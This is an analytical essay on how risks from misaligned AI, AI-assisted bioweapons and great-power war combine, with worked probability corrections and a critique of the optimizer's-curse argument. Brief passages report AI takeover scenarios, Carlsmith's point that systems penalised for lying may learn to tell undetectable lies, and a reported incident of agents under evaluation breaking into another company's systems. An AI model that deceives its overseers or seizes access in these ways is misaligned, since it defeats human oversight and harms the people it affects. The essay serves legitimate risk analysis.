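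Clare discusses how AI could lead to war, including through preventive attacks and races to develop the technology first. He thinks AI could make war more likely, but he doesn't say how much of his one-in-three estimate comes from this effect.

### AI capability and biological attacks

The clearest published numbers for an interaction come from studies of biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated it again, assuming that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached various levels of ability.

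The median expert put the baseline chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If those rates held for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

LLMs may not cause all of the fivefold increase. A world where LLMs can match expert virologists by 2028 probably also has better AI tools for designing proteins and automating laboratories, and a forecaster should take those into account. The 1.5% is the right probability for someone who learns that LLMs have these abilities, but it would overstate the risk if LLMs gained them while all other technology stayed the same.

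The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The experts expected that protections on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would together remove most of the increase. The interaction therefore depends on policy, since a capable model can add much less risk when a would-be attacker struggles to get either its help or the materials.

This is an interaction between AI *capability* and misuse. In the basic case, the model does what a malicious user asks, so its aims don't matter. The study doesn't estimate whether an epidemic would make a misaligned system more likely to take control, or how often a misaligned system would help an attacker for reasons of its own. Its outcome is also far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The institute's 2022 tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of the world's population,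 which is about 8,000 times as many deaths as in the study's outcome.

A later randomised trial, run by Active Site in 2025, tested part of the link between capability and risk by measuring whether access to LLMs improves people's laboratory skills. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They predicted that such an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that LLMs improved performance fivefold.

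A fivefold improvement in skill could double the risk if only some of the danger came from people who need that kind of help. If they accounted for a quarter of the risk and the improvement made them five times as dangerous, the total would be 75% + 5 × 25%, or 200% of the original. The other 75% might come from states and skilled scientists who can already do the work, or from attackers who fail at other steps, such as planning. This illustrative calculation shows why an analyst can't multiply a risk by the improvement measured in a laboratory.

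*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the same kind of link for attackers who act alone. Its model combines historical cases with expert judgement. If AI enabled another 10% of undergraduates in science and engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also did well in a test of attack planning, the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Another version of the report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

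In the second version, the increase amounts to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the 0.85 percentage point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached similar medians, though all were very uncertain. The estimate covers only lone attackers, so it excludes a state that uses AI to develop a biological weapon during a war, which would link misuse to conflict.

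### Interactions described without numbers

Several other works describe how dangers combine but give no probabilities. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. The same shock would have done much less damage to a healthy society.

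An estimator who judged each of those harms separately might reasonably give each a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the total would then be negligible even if the harms were very dangerous together. Kasirzadeh's argument gives a reason to look for these combinations, but it doesn't establish how likely they are. Ord's objection to double catastrophes is weaker here because the harms accumulate over years and worsen one another, so they don't need to coincide by chance.

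*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces six kinds of risk step by step from an initial hazard to the resulting harm. They include biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, and geopolitical risk. Its diagrams could help an analyst find places where two pathways meet, such as a cyberattack that also gives a misaligned system access to military networks. To calculate the total risk, the analyst would still need a probability for each step and an estimate of how that probability changes when another pathway is already under way.

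RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines in turn whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological pathogens or malicious geoengineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Neither gives a probability for a catastrophe that combines misalignment, misuse and conflict.

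### How far the numbers reach

The estimates that do have numbers measure very different things.

| Estimate | What changes | Outcome | Risk without the change | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Great-power war is possible | Existential catastrophe from any cause, 100 years | 15% | 16.7% |
| Clare, using midpoints | A great-power war happens | Existential catastrophe from new weapons by 2100 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
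| Forecasting Research Institute | LLMs reach the stated capabilities | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, one year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities* | AI helps more people make pathogens and plan attacks | Epidemic from a lone attacker, one year | 0.15% | 1.0% |

War's effect looks much smaller in the first row than in the second mostly because Ord's 16.7% averages over futures with and without a war. If the chance of war is 35%, as in Clare's model, and the whole effect comes from wars that actually happen, Ord's figures imply a total risk of about 20% given a war. War would then add nearly five percentage points in Ord's case and nearly four in Clare's.

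Ord's estimate comes closest to linking all three routes, because removing war would presumably lower the risks from both unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. But he doesn't say how much each risk would fall, and he doesn't separately estimate the effect of misuse on misalignment. The epidemic studies don't estimate that effect either, only how AI changes the chance of an attack. A calculation for all three routes would also need the chance that a misaligned system takes control during a war in which someone has already used AI to build a weapon.

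## How much could omitted interactions change the published figures?

No published estimate seems to connect all three routes, so finding out how much the missing links matter means trying out numbers. The calculations below are illustrative, and their inputs are invented unless a source is named. With moderate inputs, most corrections multiply a figure by between 0.9 and 2.3. That matters, but forecasters disagree with each other by much more.

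### Subtracting overlap

Overlap between routes matters when an analyst has added their probabilities together. If two routes are independent, their overlap is the product of their probabilities, so it is tiny when both are small and grows quickly as they rise.

| Two route estimates (invented) | Sum | Points removed if independent | Points removed if overlap is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 1 |
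| 10% and 3% | 13% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 20% and 20% | 40% | 4 | 20 |
| 40% and 40% | 80% | 16 | 40 |

In percentage points, overlap between the routes to catastrophe matters mainly for people with high estimates. Someone who adds routes of 10% and 3% overstates the total by only 0.3 points if the routes are independent. Someone who adds two routes of 40% overstates it by 16 points if they are independent, and by 40 if the two catastrophes always happen together. Complete overlap halves the sum of two equal routes whatever their size, but for routes of 1% each, that is only one point.

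Carlsmith's 5% and the answers to the AI Impacts surveys are not sums of separate estimates, so they don't need this kind of subtraction.

Ferson and colleagues list the idea that analysts can ignore dependence altogether among the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis. Ignoring it introduces little error when small risks overlap only by chance, but more when one route to catastrophe makes another more likely.

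### A war that makes takeover more likely

Suppose that misaligned AI has a 5% chance of taking over if there is no great-power war and a 15% chance if there is one. Both numbers are invented. For the chance of war, take the 35% by 2100 from Clare. The probability of takeover is then

65% × 5% + 35% × 15% = 8.5%.

War occurs in about a third of these futures but in more than 60% of the takeovers. In general, if *p* is the probability of takeover in peacetime, *w* is the chance of war and *m* is the number of times likelier that takeover is in wartime, then

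total = *p* × [1 + *w* × (*m* − 1)].

The table keeps *p* at 5% and varies the other two.

| Takeover risk in war, compared with peace | 10% chance of war | 23% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Twice | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Three times | 6.0% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Five times | 7.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Ten times | 9.5% | 15.4% | 20.8% | 27.5% |

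The total doubles when *w* × (*m* − 1) equals 1. With a 35% chance of war, takeover would have to be about 3.9 times as likely in wartime as in peacetime. With a 10% chance, it would have to be 11 times as likely.

This correction applies only if the original 5% was an estimate of the risk in peacetime. If the estimator had already averaged over war and peace, and believed that war triples the risk, then the 5% is a weighted average of about 2.9% in peace and 8.8% in war. Raising it to 8.5% would count the effect of war twice.

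An estimator may also have considered war but underestimated its probability. If they assumed a 10% chance of war and believed that war triples the risk, a total of 5% implies a peacetime risk of about 4.2%. If the chance of war is really 35%, the corrected total is 7.1%. The right correction could therefore be the full 3.5 points, about 2 points or nothing, depending on what the estimator assumed about war, and most estimates are published without that information.

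Carlsmith's 5% isn't conditional on peace, so 8.5% doesn't correct it. He describes a feedback loop in which each competitor's tolerance for risk pushes the others to accept more, until they match it or drop out. But he also notes that drug companies compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. His probabilities presumably reflect both points to some degree.

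The two estimates also cover different periods, since Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and Clare's chance of war runs to 2100. If the annual chance of war is constant, 35% between 2022 and 2100 implies about 23% by 2070, and the total falls from 8.5% to 7.3%. Even 7.3% is a little high, because a war can't contribute to a takeover that has already happened. But Clare later put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, which would bring the total back to at least 8.3%.

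### Where could a multiplier come from?

The threefold effect of war is made up, and a published figure would be better. Clare's model is one of the few places where readers can inspect the numbers behind one. At the midpoints of the ranges in the previous section, war makes deployment of a new military technology nearly three times as likely and catastrophe after deployment about 1.7 times as likely, which together multiply the risk by 4.8. The bottom of every range gives a multiplier of 30, and the top gives 3.9.

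Applying the multiplier of 4.8 to a peacetime risk of 5% would give a total of about 11.7%. Applying the multiplier of 30 would give a wartime risk of 150%, which is impossible, so a large multiplier for a very small risk can't simply be applied to a bigger one. Clare's figures are also for new weapons in general, so they offer only weak guidance about misaligned AI.

### A compound route that nobody counted

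The wartime deployment described at the start led to catastrophe only because there was both a war and a misaligned system. If an estimate left out such cases entirely, their probability should be added to its total. They would double that total only if, together, they were as likely as all the catastrophes it already counts.

That condition is easy to meet when the total is low but gets harder as the total rises. The last two columns use Clare's estimate of a 35% chance of war. The last column also assumes that half of wars lead someone to deploy a misaligned system in a hurry.

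| Published total | Compound catastrophes needed to double it | Share of wars that must end this way | Share of hurried deployments that must end this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of all futures | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 5% of all futures | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 20% of all futures | 57.1% | 114% (impossible) |

Someone with a total of 1% should therefore be more careful about omitted combinations than someone with a total of 20%, because it takes only about one war in 35 to make a difference to the lower total.

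Even a scenario that requires all three routes can matter to the lowest estimates. Suppose a war comes with a 10% chance that someone uses AI to release a devastating pathogen, and the release gives a misaligned system a 10% chance of exploiting the chaos to kill everyone. If the chance of war is 35%, the probability of all three happening is 0.35%. Adding that would nearly double the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI, if they hadn't already considered it, but would raise a 20% estimate only to 20.35%.

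### War could also delay AI

Most of the corrections for war so far raise the total. But a war might also slow AI development, which could lower the risk of takeover. The same literature on the dangers of war contains arguments for this.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive during a war, there would be attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret government projects and little room for safety research or coordination. It also says that the two countries could delay AI development if they sabotaged each other hard enough. Sabotage might not require open war. An article in Lawfare argues that if Beijing concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough, it could look for ways to slow American progress. China has already restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets in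 response to American restrictions on technology.

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to his first premise, that the relevant AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070. Suppose war lowers that probability to 45% but makes such systems three times as dangerous once they are possible. The overall wartime risk is then about 2.1 times the peacetime risk instead of three times. If the peacetime risk is 5%, the total risk is 6.9% instead of 8.5%, so the delay cancels almost half of the increase.

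If war made the systems only 20% more dangerous, the delay would outweigh the added danger, and the total would fall to 4.7%. The two effects would cancel out at an increase of about 44%.

Two things weaken this argument. First, an estimate with a deadline leaves out any catastrophe after that date, so a delay can lower the estimate without lowering the risk. The risk itself falls only if people use the extra time well or the delay becomes permanent. Second, war can speed up technology. Clare notes that militaries make larger and riskier investments when they expect a war, and that the Soviet Union and Germany devoted about 75% of their economies to the Second World War at its height. A government that spent a similar share today could build many data centres, unless the enemy kept destroying them.

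### Disasters that prompt safeguards

A misuse disaster short of an existential catastrophe could frighten governments into controlling AI. People in AI governance call such events warning shots. Carlsmith uses the term for misaligned behaviour in systems weak enough for people to correct. He thinks early warning shots are better than late ones because they are easier to contain and leave researchers more time to respond.

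*Warning shots* argues that a warning shot doesn't have to be a disaster. It gives the example of an incident in July 2026 in which, METR reported, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Politicians could wait for a disaster before responding to most other dangers, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, and leaders who understood this would want to act sooner. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that much more significant action "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". That suggests a visible disaster could change what some powerful people are willing to support.

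There are good reasons to doubt that it would work. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions an event would have to meet, including that it comes early enough, people blame AI for it, and they turn against further AI development. It finds that an AI-assisted pandemic would probably not meet the last two. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and knowing a pathogen's origin wouldn't show whether a chatbot had helped to design it. AI would probably also help with the medical response, which would be an argument for developing AI faster. Even COVID-19, with 15 to 35 million extra deaths, led only to the weak response that Ord described.

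*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point. In its hypothetical scenario, AI companies respond to a terrorist's bioweapon by saying that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must rush ahead to build a better defence.

Carlsmith adds that developers can recognise a problem without solving it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which behaviour people will notice, so warning signs may become rarer even though the problem remains.

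Suppose that a serious misuse disaster happens in 20% of futures, and that the risk of takeover is otherwise 5%. If the disaster leads to safeguards that halve the later risk of takeover, the overall risk falls to 4.5%. If it leads governments to speed up AI development and the later risk rises by half, the overall risk rises to 5.5%. An analyst who thinks the two responses equally likely should therefore leave the estimate at 5%.

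Conflict could determine which response occurs. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that a hostile state using AI to attack power or water supplies would probably do so during a wider crisis, and that the public would blame the state instead of the technology. The same attack by criminals in peacetime might lead to stricter rules. An estimator who expects warning shots to bring new safeguards should therefore expect this less in futures with a war. Ord's total of 1 in 6 already assumes that humanity responds as the danger grows, so lowering it to account for new safeguards would count that response twice.

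Protective effects can also change a low risk by less than harmful ones can. An event that happens in 35% of futures can remove at most 35% of a risk that is otherwise the same in every future, which would lower a 5% risk of takeover to 3.25%. An event that made takeover certain in those futures would raise the total to 38%. This difference in possible size doesn't mean that harmful effects are more likely.

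### Catastrophes that come first

When an earlier catastrophe could prevent a later one, an analyst has to multiply the later risk by the chance of surviving until then. A 3% chance of an earlier catastrophe lowers a later risk of 5% to 4.85%. If both risks are 40%, the later one falls to 24%.

The reduction in the second case is 16 points, the same as the overlap expected by chance between two routes of 40% each, because both calculations multiply the same two numbers. An analyst who has already subtracted the overlap shouldn't subtract anything more for forestalling.

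This effect requires the first disaster to be bad enough to stop AI development, and some disasters might not be. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a severe pandemic that leaves governments too busy to regulate AI but hardly slows the companies building it. In that case, the pandemic would raise the risk of a second disaster.

### Compared with the disagreement between forecasters

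In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. None of the illustrative corrections to a single estimate of 5% changes it by a factor close to eight, unless war makes takeover far more than ten times as likely.

The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% seems much more likely to come mostly from disagreement about AI itself than from interactions that only the experts counted. If war were the only omitted link, and had a 35% chance of happening, it would have to make extinction from AI about 21 times as likely to raise 0.38% to 3%.

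Correcting the same omission in both groups' estimates might not bring them closer together. Including the chance of a war that triples the risk would raise the experts' figure from 3% to 5.1% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 0.65%, so the experts' would still be about eight times as high. But including an omitted combination of risks that adds one percentage point to each would give 4% and 1.38%, narrowing the gap to about three times, because one point is a much larger relative increase for the superforecasters.

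### Could the top estimates be 50,000 times too high?

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) uses the optimizer's curse to argue for a much larger correction in the opposite direction. When people rank several uncertain estimates, the ones they have overestimated tend to rise to the top.

In titotal's example, threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B 1%. An evaluator estimates B almost correctly at 1.1%, but puts A at 2%, which is eight times too high and makes A look like the greatest danger. If the evaluator had underestimated A instead, A wouldn't have ranked first. So the highest figure on a list is likely to be too high even if the evaluator has no general bias towards pessimism.

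To estimate the size of the effect, titotal simulated an evaluator who considers 100 threats.

- Each threat gets a true probability from a power law, a distribution in which large values are rare. A threat ten times as dangerous is ten times less common, and none is below 1 in 10 million.
- The evaluator's estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random error. About two-thirds of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction.
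- The evaluator picks the threat with the highest estimate, and titotal compares that estimate with the truth.

In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. The true probability was about the median for all threats in the model, so the evaluator had picked out an ordinary threat. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

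The size of the errors is less arbitrary than it may sound, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* includes a survey in which AI experts' answers about extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 1,000 threats | About 1,000,000 times |
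| 100 threats (default) | About 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| Smaller errors and more variation between threats | More than 100 times |

The row for ten threats is closest to Ord's table, which has eleven entries, although titotal argues that Ord must have informally dismissed many others. Dividing Ord's 10% for unaligned AI by 1,000 would give 0.01%, and a war that multiplied the average by 1.7 would raise that to only 0.017%.

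### Objections to the model

Several readers objected to the inputs. dan.pandori said that the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the true dangers in the simulation differ by a factor of about 100 while the errors span a factor of 100 million. In reply, titotal ran the version in the last row of the table, and the curse was still large even though the true dangers varied far more. In one run, the most dangerous threat was ten million times as dangerous as the least.

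Another reader, Jack_S, pointed out that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the beginning. Under its power law, the chance that any given threat has a probability above 1% is 1 in 100,000, so there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a list of 100 contains one. Anyone who accepts the power law should think a 5% estimate for AI is almost certainly wrong before considering any ranking.

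According to titotal, the minimum probability is arbitrary because raising it shifts all the true values without changing the typical overestimate. That holds only while the values stay small, because no estimate can exceed 100%. A 50,000-fold overestimate is possible only if the true probability is below 0.002%. If the real risk from AI is 1%, nobody can have overestimated it by more than 100 times. The headline figure depends on the risk being tiny, so it can't be independent evidence that the risk is tiny.

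Jim Buhler asked where the starting assumption should come from. Someone comparing health programmes knows that most have moderate effects, so they can treat an extraordinary result with suspicion. There is no similar record for existential risks. This seems to be the model's deepest problem, and titotal agrees that the model is hard to validate and that the power law is its weakest part.

Another objection is that most people who estimate AI risk never ranked a list of threats, but were asked about AI or studied it for other reasons. According to titotal, they were asked because earlier writers had ranked AI highly, and those writers' errors spread through a close-knit community. Jack_S finds this hard to believe, since researchers from quite different backgrounds have come to worry about AI, often before anyone put numbers on it. These researchers have also had new evidence to learn from,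 while the simulated evaluator never updates its estimates.

The model also leaves out correlation between threats, which matters for interactions. In earlier work on the same effect, titotal found that correlated errors weaken the curse and correlated true values strengthen it. Estimates for AI, war and pandemics probably have both kinds of correlation. A pessimist may overestimate all three, which leaves their order unchanged, and an arms race could raise the true risk of all three. On balance, titotal expects correlation to weaken the curse.

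The basic mechanism is sound and is a good reason to distrust the highest number on any list of guesses. But the simulation doesn't establish a discount of 50,000, or even of 100, and titotal says there isn't enough data to justify a precise figure.

The same caution applies to searching for omitted interactions. Ord's eleven entries form 55 possible pairs. If an analyst guessed how likely each pair was to combine into a catastrophe and added the highest guess to the total, they would be selecting for overestimates, as titotal describes. A compound route is a good reason to double an estimate only if there is evidence for that route, such as a mechanism whose steps other people can check.
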